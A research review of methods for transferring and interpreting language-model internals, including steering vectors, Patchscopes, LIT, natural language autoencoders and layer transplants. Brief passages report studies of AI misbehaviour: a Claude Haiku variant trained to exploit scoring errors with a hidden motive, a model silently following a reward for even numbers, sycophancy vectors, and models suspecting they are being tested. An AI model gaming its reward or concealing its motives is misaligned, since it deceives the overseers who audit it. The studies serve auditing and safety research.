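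This table gives accuracy on GSM8K for six pairs of base models, meaning models that have had no training as assistants.

| Sender and receiver | Sender, asked for steps (%) | Receiver, asked for the answer (%) | The same, with the vector (%) | Receiver, asked for steps (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen1.5, 14B to 7B | 77.3 | 9.2 | 56.0 | 64.4 |
| Qwen1.5, 7B to 14B | 64.4 | 16.0 | 74.4 | 77.3 |
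| OLMo-2, 13B to 7B | 67.1 | 10.0 | 36.1 | 53.8 |
| OLMo-2, 1B to 7B | 35.0 | 10.0 | 63.4 | 53.8 |
| Gemma-2, 9B to 2B | 66.6 | 5.8 | 9.5 | 13.3 |
| Gemma-2, 2B to 9B | 13.3 | 3.0 | 60.1 | 66.6 |

The gains are large, and they can't come from leaked answers or from a preference for one number, since the answers differ from question to question. The replies also became longer and showed the steps of the calculation. When asked how many meters James runs in a week if he does three 60-meter sprints three times a week, Qwen1.5-14B answered 180 without the vector. With the vector, it multiplied 9 by 60 and answered 540.

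### Did the ability come from the sender?

In the last two rows of the table, the receiver's gain doesn't match the sender's ability. Gemma-2-2B can hardly solve these problems even when asked to reason, so it can't have passed on that ability, yet its vector raised the 9B model's score from 3.0% to 60.1%. In the other direction, the sender had the ability and the receiver gained almost nothing. Scores with the vector follow how well the receiver does when simply asked to reason, and depend little on how good the sender is. For OLMo-2-7B, the vector from the 1B sender even worked better than the one from the 13B sender.

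Balasubramanian and colleagues found that transfer from small models to large ones usually gave larger gains than the reverse. They suggest that large models contain the mechanisms of small ones and others besides, so a small model's direction can activate something in a large model, but the reverse is not always true. Elicitation predicts the asymmetry more simply, because a larger model usually has more existing ability to bring out.

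The details of the map reduce the sender's role further. The researchers chose k separately for each pair of models and each test, and in three cases they chose k = 1. With k = 1, the map can produce only one direction, the one that best summarizes the receiver's own states, whatever vector goes in. Since the method also sets the vector's length, the sender determines at most whether it points forwards or backwards at each layer. In one of these cases, Gemma-2-9B on a set of simple word problems called SVAMP, accuracy rose from 21.0% to 74.3% even though almost nothing specific to reasoning can have passed from the 2B model.

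The study mainly compares its method with the receiver alone, the receiver asked for steps, and models trained as assistants. None of these comparisons shows what another vector of the same size would do, and the k = 1 cases suggest that it might have a large effect. *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis in Jacobian-Space* (2026) has stricter comparisons for a similar kind of transfer, including a random direction and a map fitted on wrongly paired concepts.

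A transfer can fail because the receiving model lacks the ability or because the vector was translated badly. *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions Within and Across Language Models?* (2026) points out that a translated direction can work only as far as the map aligns the two models' directions for the same concept. *Transferring Linear Features Across Language Models With Model Stitching* (2025) gives an example with the same two sizes of Gemma-2. In a language-steering test with Bulgarian and English, the 2B model reached 31% accuracy with its own vector and 1% with one translated from the 9B model. The 2B model could respond to such a vector, so the translation must have failed. For reasoning, the 2B model's low score when asked for steps does suggest a missing ability. Adding a reasoning vector extracted from the 2B model itself would help confirm this.

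The best evidence for capability transfer comes from a second set of experiments by Balasubramanian and colleagues. They contrasted a base model with its post-trained version, which had been trained further as an assistant. They asked every model to reason in steps, so the vector had to add something that the prompt did not. A vector from Qwen3-4B raised Qwen3-14B-Base's accuracy from 61.1% to 71.3% on AGIEval Math, a set of exam problems. They had computed the vector on a different mathematics dataset, without using the test questions or others like them.

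The 71.3% is also higher than the post-trained 14B model's 67.8%. However, the post-trained 4B model scored 75.6%, which suggests that the test understates what the post-trained 14B model can do.

This technically meets the definition of capability transfer, since the message helped the receiver answer questions whose answers it did not contain. But there is only weak evidence that the receiver gained a new ability. The base model could already solve most of the problems, and the vector made it choose from a narrower range of opening words. Balasubramanian and colleagues think that the vector brings out dormant abilities. Two tests without the vector would help to check this. The first would make the receiver start with the favored opening words, and the second would give it many attempts at each problem. If it sometimes solves the newly solved problems without the vector, then the vector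 has made success more reliable without adding an ability.

Vectors that change a habit seem to transfer well between models of different sizes. *VERS* (2026) took a direction from a 1.7B Qwen3 model and translated it into models of up to 235B. With its strength tuned for each model, the translated direction shortened reasoning and reduced the number of paragraphs expressing doubt at every size, though a large model can write less without learning anything from a small one.

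### Changing what the labels mean

A fixed preference for one output does little to raise a model's score when every question has its own numerical answer. But many tests of *activation steering* (adding vectors to hidden states) have only two or three possible answers, usually marked with letters. In *What Does Activation Steering Control?*, Gao, Peng and colleagues (2026) examined what the vector carries in such tests by keeping it fixed and changing which letter stood for which answer.

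Their main test uses NormBank, a collection of situations in which some behavior is taboo, normal or expected. To build the vectors, they used A for taboo, B for normal and C for expected. They made one vector towards "expected" by taking the model's average state just before it answers in situations where the behavior is expected, and subtracting the average where it is taboo. For another, they subtracted the average where it is normal. Then they took situations they had not used to build the vectors and changed the key so that, for example, A meant expected, B taboo and C normal. With this new key, a vector should favor A if it carries the judgment, but C if it carries the old letter.

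The table shows the change in the log-probability of the favored answer relative to the opposite one, after subtracting the effect of random vectors of the same length. The values are averages over four models and three pairs of answers.

| Meaning of A, B, C in the test | Shift towards the old letter | Shift towards the intended meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Taboo, normal, expected (as when built) | 4.63 | 4.63 |
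| Expected, taboo, normal | 3.00 | −0.33 |
| Normal, expected, taboo | 3.07 | −0.97 |
| Normal, taboo, expected | 3.56 | 0.56 |
| Taboo, expected, normal | 4.13 | 2.18 |
| Expected, normal, taboo | 3.19 | 0.02 |

With the original key, the vectors appear to work very well, and testing them on new situations can't correct this impression because the letters stay the same. When Gao and colleagues built the vectors, C was the right reply in every situation where the behavior was expected. Averaging over many pairs removes what is particular to each situation but keeps both the judgment and the letter. Under the same key, both push toward the same reply on every new question, so a larger test set only measures their combined effect more precisely.

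Changing the key lets us estimate the two parts separately. If the total effect is a push towards a letter plus a push towards a meaning, the first three rows give about 3.6 for the letter and 1.1 for the meaning. These values are close to the averages of the last three rows, 3.6 and 0.9. So the vectors carried some of the judgment, but roughly three quarters of the apparent success came from the letters.

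Gao and colleagues then replaced the labels A, B and C with X, Y and Z or with 1, 2 and 3, and changed the order of the rows. The effect weakened but still followed the label's place in its series (C, Z or 3) more than the row where the label appeared. In this larger test, three of the four models followed the old label more than the meaning, while Qwen2.5-7B followed the meaning more.

They also located the part of the vector responsible for the letter effect. They found the directions in the hidden state that most strongly change the relative scores of the answer letters, and split the vector into the part along those directions and the rest. The first part has 15.4% of the vector's squared length, but by itself it produced 96.3% of the shift towards the old letter, while the rest produced 1.0%. A vector built purely to favor one letter over another had about twice the effect of the original,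 so a high score under the original key doesn't require any information about social norms.

When Gao and colleagues took the states at the end of the situation, before the model had read the list of answers, the shift in probability towards the old letter fell from 0.218 to 0.004. Researchers can therefore fix the vector before the model sees the labels, as well as before they choose the question, but they still have to check that such a vector does anything useful.

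Social Chemistry 101, where the model rates actions as bad, ok or good, was an exception. The vectors followed the meaning rather than the old labels under all five changed keys. The choice of layer may explain this, because these vectors came from middle layers, and on NormBank the vectors followed the old letters only in later layers.

Function vectors can fail the same test. Shih and colleagues gave the right answer one of two arbitrary labels and then swapped the labels. Without a vector, Qwen followed the assigned labels in 93.3% of pairs and Llama in 70.3%. But the function vectors didn't push either model towards whichever label marked the right answer, and that part of their effect was slightly negative in both.

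Testing a vector on free-form replies avoids labels and can give the opposite result from a two-choice test. Gao and colleagues tested published vectors for two Llama 2 models in both formats. A vector for refusing requests greatly raised the score for the refusing option in the two-choice test, but judges found no increase in refusals when the models wrote their own replies. A vector for sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear, did not raise the two-choice score but made the written replies clearly more sycophantic.

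## Explanations that one model writes about another

Researchers who copy a hidden state into another run have to infer its content from the change in the output. A simpler method is to have a language model describe the state in words. The sender is then the model under study, the message is one or more of its hidden states, and the receiver is an *interpreter*, a language model that takes in those states and answers questions about them. The answers are easy to read, but they may draw on the interpreter's own knowledge. If a state contains only the name of a country, the interpreter can still supply the country's currency, and a researcher may wrongly conclude that the currency was in the state.

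### Patchscopes and Latent Interpretation Tuning

Ghandeharioun and colleagues introduced one such method, Patchscopes, in 2024. It patches a single state, usually the last token's, into a prompt such as "The name of the city is", and the interpreter completes the sentence. An interpreter that is a copy of the sender needs no training. Researchers usually try every layer of the interpreter and count a success at any layer, so a model with 32 layers has 32 chances to produce the answer.

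Pan, Chen and Steinhardt (2024), in *LATENTQA*, argued that such methods are brittle because a middle-layer state looks very different from a model's usual input. Their method, Latent Interpretation Tuning (LIT), trains the interpreter to answer questions about the sender's states. In one example, the sender is given the prompt "Be a pirate. What color is the sky?" The interpreter receives the sender's states from layer 15 and the question "What is the model's goal?", and learns to reply "To sail the Seven Seas." The training set had 16,732 such examples. The interpreter could take a shortcut by reading the words of the instruction from the states, so in part of the data Pan and colleagues withheld the instruction's states and kept only those of the text after it, which still contain some information about the instruction.

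In one test, the interpreter answered questions about the subject of a text, such as which sport LeBron James plays. On average, LIT's accuracy was 38.2 points higher than that of earlier interpreters and 32.2 points higher than that of linear classifiers. In another test, the interpreter had to recover a hidden instruction from the states of the user's message alone. It beat GPT-4, which could read both the message and the reply, by 10.8 points. The second result is better evidence that the interpreter uses the states, because GPT-4's score shows how much a model can guess from the visible text. But the hidden instruction was part of the sender's input, so this test can't show whether an interpreter can report what the sender knows.

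### The same questions with only the text

Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues (2026), in *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?*, made a similar comparison for the first kind of test. Their *input-only baseline* gave the interpreter the sender's input text and the question, but no hidden states. The sender and interpreter were copies of the same model, and a reply counted as right if the answer appeared in its first 20 tokens.

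| Accuracy | Llama, LIT | Llama, Patchscopes | Llama, text only | Ministral, LIT | Ministral, Patchscopes | Ministral, text only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Currency of a country | 0.79 | 0.31 | 0.82 | 0.77 | 0.14 | 0.85 |
| Country of a food | 0.45 | 0.21 | 0.58 | 0.48 | 0.01 | 0.45 |
| Athlete's position | 0.66 | 0.41 | 0.59 | 0.59 | 0.22 | 0.57 |
| Athlete's sport | 0.84 | 0.73 | 0.76 | 0.78 | 0.61 | 0.83 |
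| Maker of a product | 0.67 | 0.32 | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.47 | 0.68 |
| Constellation of a star | 0.41 | 0.28 | 0.43 | 0.39 | 0.15 | 0.67 |
| Average | 0.64 | 0.38 | 0.64 | 0.61 | 0.27 | 0.68 |

On average, the text alone did as well as LIT in Llama and better in Ministral. It did much better than Patchscopes in both, even though Patchscopes had many chances. LIT did significantly better than the text on the two athlete questions in Llama, but the sender can't have known anything about athletes that the interpreter didn't, because both started from the same weights. LIT's training in giving short answers may explain the difference, since a wordy reply can run past 20 tokens before it reaches the answer.

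The baseline shows that this test can't distinguish a hidden state that contains "dollar" from one that contains only "United States". In the second case, the message passes an input and the interpreter works out the answer, as with passing 3 and 2 in the modulo example. The baseline doesn't show that the interpreters ignored the hidden states, because they had no other way of learning which country or athlete the text was about.

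Li and colleagues also checked whether the hidden states hold enough of the original text to answer the questions. They trained a separate model on 8.8 million passages to turn the states back into the text that produced them, and had Llama answer from the reconstructed text. With the states of all tokens at layer 15, this method averaged 0.64, the same as LIT. With a single token's state, its best version averaged about 0.31, compared with 0.38 for Patchscopes. When Patchscopes had only one chance per question, it averaged about 0.10. An interpreter could therefore do well on this test just by recovering the text, although this doesn't prove that LIT or Patchscopes works that way.

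Shared weights seem to matter a great deal. When the researchers trained Ministral to interpret Llama's states, its average accuracy was only about 0.08.

### When the two models know different things

A better test gives the sender knowledge that the interpreter lacks. Li and colleagues invented a set of people, wrote biographies of and interviews with them, and fine-tuned the sender on these texts. Each person had a country, a favorite food and four other favorites. In the first version, the facts suited the people's names, so a reader could guess some of the facts from the names. In the second, the researchers shuffled the facts among the people. In the third, even the countries and foods were invented. The table shows accuracy averaged over the six kinds of fact, with Llama as both sender and interpreter.

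| Facts the sender had learned | Text only | Patchscopes | LIT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Facts that suit the name | 0.15 | 0.23 | 0.33 |
| The same facts, shuffled | 0.01 | 0.12 | 0.04 |
| Made-up countries, foods and so on | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |

In the first version, LIT scored about twice as high as the baseline, which could easily be mistaken for success in reading the sender's knowledge. But when the facts no longer suited the names, its score fell almost to zero. Patchscopes kept more of its score, mainly on sports and board games, where there are few common answers and 32 chances to give the right one. The interpreters' answers also matched the original facts more often than the shuffled ones, although the sender had learned only the latter. As in He and Wu's swaps, the two explanations predict different answers, and the actual answers followed the interpreter's own associations.

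The zeros in the last row are harder to interpret. The sender had learned the made-up facts, but the copied states came from layers 1 to 15 of 32, and a model may not retrieve a fact until a later layer. A linear classifier trained on the sender's states provides a partial check. It averaged only 0.25 on a larger set of people, with at most ten options for each fact. The interpreter may have failed partly because the copied states held little information about the facts.

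Li and colleagues then fine-tuned the interpreter on made-up facts as well. Patchscopes now averaged 0.35 and LIT 0.24. When they replaced the sender with an ordinary Llama that hadn't been trained on the facts, the averages were 0.37 and 0.27. That Llama couldn't have supplied the answers, so the interpreter must have produced them from its own training, probably in some cases by guessing among the few options it had learned. The scores with the original sender are therefore not evidence that the interpreter extracted knowledge from it.

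### Readers that learn the task themselves

Researchers had a similar worry years earlier about *probes*, small classifiers trained to read a property from hidden states. A flexible probe can learn a task from its training examples even if the states contain little information about it. In *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, Hewitt and Liang (2019) measured this by comparing a real task with a *control task*. The real task was to label each word with one of 45 parts of speech. In the control task, each word in the vocabulary got a random label, which it kept wherever it appeared. The language model couldn't have learned these labels, so the probe had to memorize them. The probe's *selectivity* is its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task.

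A linear probe trained on the states of ELMo, an early language model, scored 97.2% on the real task and 71.2% on the control task. The difference, called selectivity, was 26.0 points. A small neural network scored 97.3% and 92.8%, for a selectivity of 4.5. The network could learn almost any labeling of the words, so its high accuracy is weaker evidence about ELMo. Cutting its hidden layer from 1,000 units to 10 raised its selectivity to 16.6 and lowered its accuracy on the real task by only 0.1 points. Researchers still use such controls. For example, Mehrafarin and Konstas gave the same random label to all states at the same position in the reasoning, to measure how much their classifiers could learn from position alone.

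A control task, which tests a reader on random labels, is harder to interpret when the reader is a language model. In *Probing via Prompting* (2022), such a reader scored 74.48% on random labels, only 19.80 points below its score on real parts of speech. By this measure it was the least selective reader in the study, though another test suggested the opposite. The paper questions the assumption that only the reader can contribute to success on random labels. A state that clearly identifies a word also makes that word's label easier to learn.

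An interpreter that has already learned the answers creates a different problem. Suppose a control task gave each country a random currency. An interpreter not trained on that task would fail it and so look highly selective, even if it had read only the country's name from the state and supplied "dollar" itself. An input-only baseline would reveal this, as would testing with facts that only the sender has learned. Li and colleagues' shuffled facts are also random, but the sender has learned them, so a high score would have been a good sign, unlike a high score on a control task.

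### Natural language autoencoders

LIT can learn only from questions whose answers researchers already know. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues removed this requirement in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (2026). Their system, a natural language autoencoder (NLA) developed at Anthropic, has two parts. A *verbalizer* receives a hidden state and describes it in up to about 500 tokens. A *reconstructor* reads only the description and tries to reproduce the state. Both parts start as copies of the model under study.

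The quality of the reconstruction is the fraction of variance explained,

FVE = 1 − E‖h − ĥ‖² / E‖h − h̄‖²,

where h is the original state, ĥ is the reconstruction, h̄ is the average state, and E means an average over many states. An FVE of 1 means perfect reconstruction, and 0 means doing no better than always guessing the average state. Reinforcement learning rewards the verbalizer for descriptions that lead to a close reconstruction, while the reconstructor learns to map those descriptions back to the states.

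A description can get a high score without being readable or true. In early experiments, some NLAs began to produce garbled text while their FVE rose. The researchers therefore first trained both parts on summaries by Claude Opus 4.5, which were its guesses about what a model would be attending to while reading given snippets of text. This training alone gave an FVE of about 0.3 to 0.4, and reinforcement learning raised it to between 0.6 and 0.8.

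The reconstructor receives only the description, so a high FVE shows that the description carries information about the state. To check whether this information came from the words' ordinary meaning, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues paraphrased the descriptions, reordered their points and translated them into French. FVE fell only slightly, which suggests that the NLA wasn't using a code based on particular wording.

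But many of the statements were false. For example, an NLA given a text about Korean historical records named a source that wasn't in the text. Anthropic's researchers call this confabulation. In the NLA for Claude Opus 4.6, about 64% of claims about the theme of a text were true, but only 28% of claims about named entities and 24% of claims about specific details were. Claims were more often true if they recurred at several tokens. Deleting true claims hurt reconstruction more than deleting false ones, but the difference was too noisy to identify individual errors. These checks cover only claims about the input, which anyone can compare with the text, and there is no such record for checking claims about what the model was thinking.

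### False descriptions that reconstruct well

The summaries used at the start also affect how truthful an NLA becomes. In a later experiment, researchers trained two NLAs for Qwen2.5-7B, differing only in these summaries. One started from Claude's ordinary summaries, and the other from false statements that Claude was instructed to write but that were still related to the text. A newer Claude model then judged how many of each NLA's claims were plausible, meaning true of the text.

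| | Ordinary start | False start |
|---|---|---|
| FVE before reinforcement learning | 0.61 | 0.33 |
| FVE after reinforcement learning | 0.70 | 0.68 |
| Plausible claims before | 21% | 0.08% |
| Plausible claims after | 7.6% | 0.7% |

After training, the NLA with the false start reconstructed the states almost as well as the ordinary NLA, although 99.3% of its claims were implausible. Reinforcement learning also made the ordinary NLA less truthful, while its reconstructions improved.

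A false description of a model's state can still allow a perfect reconstruction of that state. Suppose the state contains the number 3. The verbalizer, which writes the description, always gives a number one too high, so it writes "the number is 4". The reconstructor, which recovers the state from the description, always subtracts one and gets 3. Paraphrasing the description or translating it into French wouldn't expose the problem, because the new version would still give the number as 4.

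Much of the result may simply come from Claude quoting the last words of a text. It usually got those words right even when it invented everything else, and they may be most of what the reconstructor needs. An NLA trained on only the final paragraph of each summary, which is about the last token, reached an FVE of 0.67.

The training removes material that is useless for reconstruction. When the researchers added "Furthermore, I think that Carthage must be destroyed" to every starting summary, the sentence disappeared from the descriptions within 100 training steps, out of about 780. A false statement that varies with the text can survive because it may still help the reconstructor.

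This experiment used a small model and little training data, so it doesn't measure the error rate of Anthropic's own NLAs. But the Opus 4.6 NLA has a reconstruction score (FVE) of only 0.61, even though a much larger share of its claims are true, so a higher score doesn't guarantee more truthful descriptions.

### Evidence that the descriptions have real content

Besides reconstruction, the evidence for NLAs includes five tests that Fraser-Taliente and colleagues ran to see whether the descriptions reveal known properties of a text or a model's behavior. Scores improved during training, though sometimes only slightly, such as from 83% to 86% on a classification test. The researchers also point out that a language model given the full input would probably do well on all five. So although the tests can compare one NLA with another, they have the same weakness as the benchmarks that Li and colleagues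 examined.

Editing a description can provide causal evidence. Opus 4.6 was completing a couplet whose first line ended in "grab it", and the NLA's description mentioned a rhyme with "rabbit". The researchers changed the rabbit to a mouse in the description, reconstructed a state from both the original and the edited description, and added the difference between those states to the model's own state. The model then rhymed with "mouse" or "house" about half the time. They note that the edit contained the word "mouse", so it may simply have made that word more likely.

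Another edit avoided this problem. A user asked for an odd number, but the system prompt rewarded even ones, and Opus 4.6 almost always gave an even number without mentioning the reward. Changing "reward" to "penalty" in the description produced more odd numbers than a random vector did. The edit didn't name the new answer, so the model must have used the changed information to choose a number. However, the behavior was fragile and didn't appear in the public version of the model. Both experiments test the reconstructor more than the verbalizer, because a person could have written the edited descriptions.

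The verbalizer plays a larger part in auditing. In one test, the audited model was a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 trained to exploit supposed errors in the system that scores its answers, for example by adding chocolate to recipes. It had learned of these errors from invented documents about an Oxford study. An AI agent had to find the motive behind the odd behavior without access to the training data. According to Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), a summary for general readers, the agent succeeded 12 to 15% of the time with an NLA and less than 3% of the time without one.

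This result shows that an NLA can be useful, but the information may not have come from the hidden states. The verbalizer started as a copy of the altered model, so its weights already held traces of the Oxford documents. It could have recognized a chocolate recipe and supplied the rest, as Li and colleagues' interpreters did with their made-up people. The main evidence against this is that an NLA for a later layer, which started from the same weights, didn't mention the scoring system. Applying the altered model's NLA to the states of an ordinary Haiku 3.5 would be a more direct test. If the descriptions still mentioned the study, that information would have come from the verbalizer's weights.

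Similar doubts apply to NLA descriptions of a model suspecting that it is being tested. Anthropic found such descriptions on 26% of problems in SWE-bench Verified, a programming benchmark, and in less than 1% of ordinary conversations. The verbalizer might produce them because it recognizes the benchmark's format from the text encoded in the state, whether or not the model itself had concluded that it was being tested. The descriptions became more common when Fraser-Taliente and colleagues added a vector for being tested to the model's states, and less common when they subtracted it. This shows that the verbalizer responds to this content when it is present, but not how often the content is present without the added vector.

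Independent checks have confirmed some NLA findings. An early version of Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English messages in Russian, and the NLA's descriptions mentioned Russian long before the reply began. This led the researchers to suspect faulty training data, and they later found training examples whose prompts had been translated into English but whose answers had not.

In December, Lindsey (2026) wrote in *Interpretability team priorities update* that newer models do more of their reasoning without writing it down, which makes tools for reading internal states more urgent. One of the Anthropic team's priorities is therefore to monitor models for misaligned reasoning that they don't put into words. But the team doesn't yet think that tools for translating hidden states into text are reliable enough to be a primary line of defense.

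### Predicting a model's answers from its rationales

A model can also explain its own answer in ordinary text, called a *rationale*. One way to judge a rationale is by whether it helps an observer predict the model's answer, a property called simulatability. But a rationale, like a reasoning trace, may reveal the answer directly. If the choices are "death", "passing out" and "exhaustion", a rationale that ends with "you are likely to be exhausted" makes the answer easy to predict without explaining why the model chose it.

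Hase, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Leakage-Adjusted Simulatability*, tried to correct for this. Their observer was T5, a small language model. It first predicted each answer from the question alone, which gives an input-only baseline, and then from the question and rationale together. The difference in accuracy is the gain from the rationale. To detect leakage, the observer also had to predict the answer from the rationale alone. If it succeeded, the rationale counted as leaking. The adjusted score is the average of the gains in the two groups:

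LAS = ½ (gain with leaking rationales + gain with non-leaking rationales).

By this test, about 85% of human rationales leaked in a set of commonsense questions, and about 97% in a set of questions about how two sentences are related. Hase and colleagues don't consider a leaking rationale bad in itself, because a good explanation often implies its conclusion.

Suppose 970 of 1,000 rationales leak. If they raise accuracy by 40 points and the other 30 have no effect, the unadjusted gain is 38.8 points, while the adjusted score, which weights the two groups equally, is 20. The adjustment removes much of the inflation, but half the score depends on 30 cases, and one changed prediction among them moves it by about 1.7 points. *Logical Satisfiability of Counterfactuals for Faithful Explanations in NLI* (2022) repeats an objection by Pruthi and colleagues that this kind of averaging can fail when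 leakage is frequent. The leakage test also counts some uninformative rationales as leaking, because a blind guess among three possible answers is right a third of the time.

Changing the question is a more direct way to reduce leakage. In *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally*, Hong and Roth (2026) gave GPT-5-mini a passage, a question and a model's answer, and had it predict the same model's answer to another question about the passage. They then added the model's explanation of its first answer and measured how many more predictions exactly matched the model's actual answers. Step-by-step reasoning raised the match rate by 24.0 points for Llama-3-8B, 22.3 for Qwen2.5-7B and 18.4 for Mistral-7B. Explanations written after the answer added 2.8 to 4.5 points, and naming the sentence that most influenced the answer added 9.9 to 16.9.

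A new question about the same passage doesn't fully prevent leakage. In one of Hong and Roth's examples, the reasoning includes a remark that the passage doesn't mention an Office of Eastern Medicine, and the new question is when that office was founded. The observer changes its prediction from a date to "no answer", which is correct. The 24.0 points include any such cases.

To see how much of the gain was specific to the model, Hong and Roth used Llama's reasoning to predict the other two models' answers, and the average gain was still 18.2 points. They conclude that most of the benefit comes from information about the task, with a smaller part specific to the model. The specific part may be even smaller than the drop from 24.0 to 18.2 suggests, because that comparison also changes which model the observer has to predict. When the observer predicted Mistral and Qwen from their own reasoning,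 the average gain was 20.3 points, only about two points more than with Llama's reasoning.

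## Copied weights, distillation and written procedures

A sender can supply its weights, train the receiver or write instructions instead of sending a message for each question. The receiver then works on new questions alone. These methods are the closest experiments come to passing on an ability, but they don't rule out answer transfer, because weights and instructions can store answers too.

### A copied output and a copied head

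Dahiya and Blondin (2026), in *Copying Before Suppression*, tried two kinds of copying on the same attention head. In one of their prompts, Mary and John go to a store, and the text breaks off after "John gave a drink to". The model should prefer Mary, the name that appears once. Early in training, Pythia models go through a phase of preferring the repeated name. At the worst point in this phase, the 160M model favored the right name in only 31.7% of prompts. The fully trained model has a head that attends to the second "John" and lowers that name's score. At the worst point, the same head gave the second "John" less than 1% of its attention.

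In an *activation graft*, the researchers run the mature model on a prompt and insert its head's output into the early model's run on the same prompt. In a *parameter transplant*, they copy the head's query, key, value and output weights into the early model, which then computes the head's output from its own states. The score below is the right name's logit (its value before conversion to a probability) minus the repeated name's logit.

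| | 160M | 410M | 1B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early model's score | −0.753 | −0.702 | −0.543 |
| Change from the graft | +0.583 | +0.752 | |
| Change from grafting a control head | +0.013 | −0.351 | |
| Change from the transplant | +1.602 | +2.578 | +1.527 |
| Accuracy before and after the transplant (%) | 31.7, 68.7 | 29.3, 89.3 | 36.3, 81.0 |

The graft shows that the mature head's output for a prompt is enough to improve the early model's choice on that prompt. The control head's output was about as large, so size alone doesn't explain the effect. But the inserted output may amount to "not John", worked out by a model that had already solved the problem. That would be close to answer transfer. Inserting the output from a prompt with other names would test this.

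The transplanted weights can't contain the name, because they were the same for every prompt and the early model had to find the repeated name itself. The transplant closed 35.3%, 67.9% and 40.5% of the gap to the mature model in the three model sizes. Multiplying the early head's output by 16 raised the 160M model's accuracy only to 36.3%, so the copied weights supplied a computation that the early head did not yet perform, rather than just a stronger version of its output.

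As a further control, Dahiya and Blondin transplanted eight other heads together, which closed at most 10.7% of the gap. This is a fairly weak control because they excluded the twenty heads that most directly favor the right name. In the 410M model, adding eight heads of that kind to the original transplant closed 88.1% of the gap.

The transplanted head may simply lower the score of the last name mentioned. In these sentences that is also the repeated name, so the head could do well without detecting repetition. The mature 160M head does respond to repetition, but only partly. Its attention to the last name fell from 0.93 to 0.68 when the output of the first layer's multilayer perceptron was replaced with the output for a prompt without a repeated name. The early model with the transplanted head could be tested on a sentence in which Alice, not John, gives the drink. If the head lowered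 Alice's score just as much, its effect would depend little on repetition.

The scores also compare only two names. At the worst point, the 160M model's most likely next token was neither name in 98.67% of prompts, so the improvement is in its preference between two names it would rarely have written.

### Layers from a reasoning model

Lee, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Transferring an analysis of human brain organization to language models*, copied whole layers from models trained to reason into models trained to follow instructions. They call this grafting, but it is a transplant in Dahiya and Blondin's terms, because the receiver computes with the copied weights. In each of six pairs, sender and receiver came from the same base model, so their layers matched in shape.

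To choose the layers, they compared each reasoning model with its base model on 87 mathematics problems, without using the answers. They looked for a run of neighboring layers where the similarity between their states and states elsewhere in the network had changed most. The selected layers made up 15 to 35% of each network.

Without further training, the transplants raised average accuracy by 3.2 points on the 87 problems, 4.2 points on AIME 2024 and 5.1 points on AIME 2025. The 95% intervals exclude zero, but they reflect only the variation between three runs on the same problems, and each AIME set has just 30 problems. In a single run on 413 other problems from the same collection as the 87, five of the six receivers improved, and the average gain was about 1.8 points.

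For comparison, Lee and colleagues transplanted three randomly placed runs of layers, each the same width as the selected run. On the 87 problems, the selected layers beat the random average in five of six models, by as much as 19.1 points in the 3B Ministral model. But in the main test, that model gained only 3.9 points over no transplant, so most of the margin came from damage done by the random transplants, as also happened with some mismatched messages.

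Layers selected and tested on the same AIME problems beat the random layers in only three of six models for 2024 and one of six for 2025. The layers chosen with the 87 problems did better than the average of other positions on all three tests in every model. The evidence that those particular layers help is therefore stronger than the evidence for the method of finding them.

Three results suggest that the copied weights did not store answers the senders had learned in training. The receivers rarely adopted wrong answers that were specific to their senders. The three Ministral receivers also improved on AIME problems that neither they nor their senders had solved. On general-knowledge questions, five of the senders scored 7.6 to 21.8 points higher than their receivers, yet the transplants changed the receivers' scores by only −5.0 to +2.8 points.

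The gains could still come from elicitation. The receivers wrote longer solutions after the transplant, so Lee and colleagues made five of the original receivers write more, to two set lengths, by adding the word "Wait" whenever they stopped too early. On the 87 problems, one of the two lengths did slightly better than the transplant in two models, but on AIME the transplant did better than both lengths in four of the five. So length alone can't explain the AIME gains, though the copied layers may have helped the receivers make better use of mathematics they already knew. Sampling many solutions from the original receivers would show how often they could already solve the newly solved problems.

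A medical model gave a clearer case of copied competence. Copying six of its layers into the general model it came from raised accuracy on medical exam questions from 63.2% to 69.6%, compared with 73.0% for the medical model itself. Replacing the same layers in the medical model with the general model's did no harm. Quirke found the reverse for attention heads, which were necessary but didn't transfer.

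### Distilling a skill and distilling facts

In distillation, a student model learns to match a teacher's probabilities for the next token. In on-policy distillation, the student writes the text and the teacher supplies its probabilities at each step, so the student gets corrections after its mistakes. *On-Policy Distillation Teaches New Skills but Not New Knowledge* (Tang and Yang, 2026) tested whether the student learns facts this way or learns how to use facts.

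The facts are 25 lookup tables that assign a random digit to every pair of digits, so a model can't infer any of a table's 100 entries from the others. A query applies a table to two four-digit numbers, one position at a time. The skill is combining queries in the right order. In a chain such as ((a ∘ b) ∘ c) ∘ d, each step uses the result just before it. In a tree such as (a ∘ b) ∘ (c ∘ d), the model has to finish one branch, work out the other and then go back to the first result.

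Every student began with 20 of the tables and practice on chains. Tang and Yang then trained copies of the student as teachers. One learned the other five tables, another learned to evaluate trees using the original 20, and a third learned both. An unchanged copy was the control. Because the teachers differed only in this extra training, they could vary facts and skill independently.

Each test tree had seven operations and a shape that appeared in neither the teacher's training nor the distillation. Averaged over four models, students of the tree teacher got 79.10% of these trees right, compared with 0.72% for students of the control teacher. Students of the fact teacher got 13.12% of single queries about the new tables right, compared with 0.03% for the control. They correctly answered 0.54% of seven-step chains that used only new tables.

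The tree result is strong evidence against answer transfer because the students solved new problems with new shapes after the teacher was removed. The students had also almost never succeeded at the start, so there was little existing ability to amplify. In a similar test, the starting Qwen3-4B student found the right answer at least once in 32 attempts on only 1.45% of the trees.

However, the title overstates the failure with facts. A query counts as right only if all four digits are right, and in one of Tang and Yang's examples the student wrote 0135 instead of 8135. If Qwen3-4B's knowledge was spread evenly over the new tables, its 10.95% accuracy on single queries implies that it got nearly 60% of the entries right, compared with 10% for guessing. The mixture of prompts implies that each new entry came up many times in training, about 450 in each of three passes.

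The result also depends on how training measures the mismatch between teacher and student. If T and S are their probabilities for each possible next token, there are two common measures:

- forward KL: Σ T log(T/S)
- reverse KL: Σ S log(S/T)

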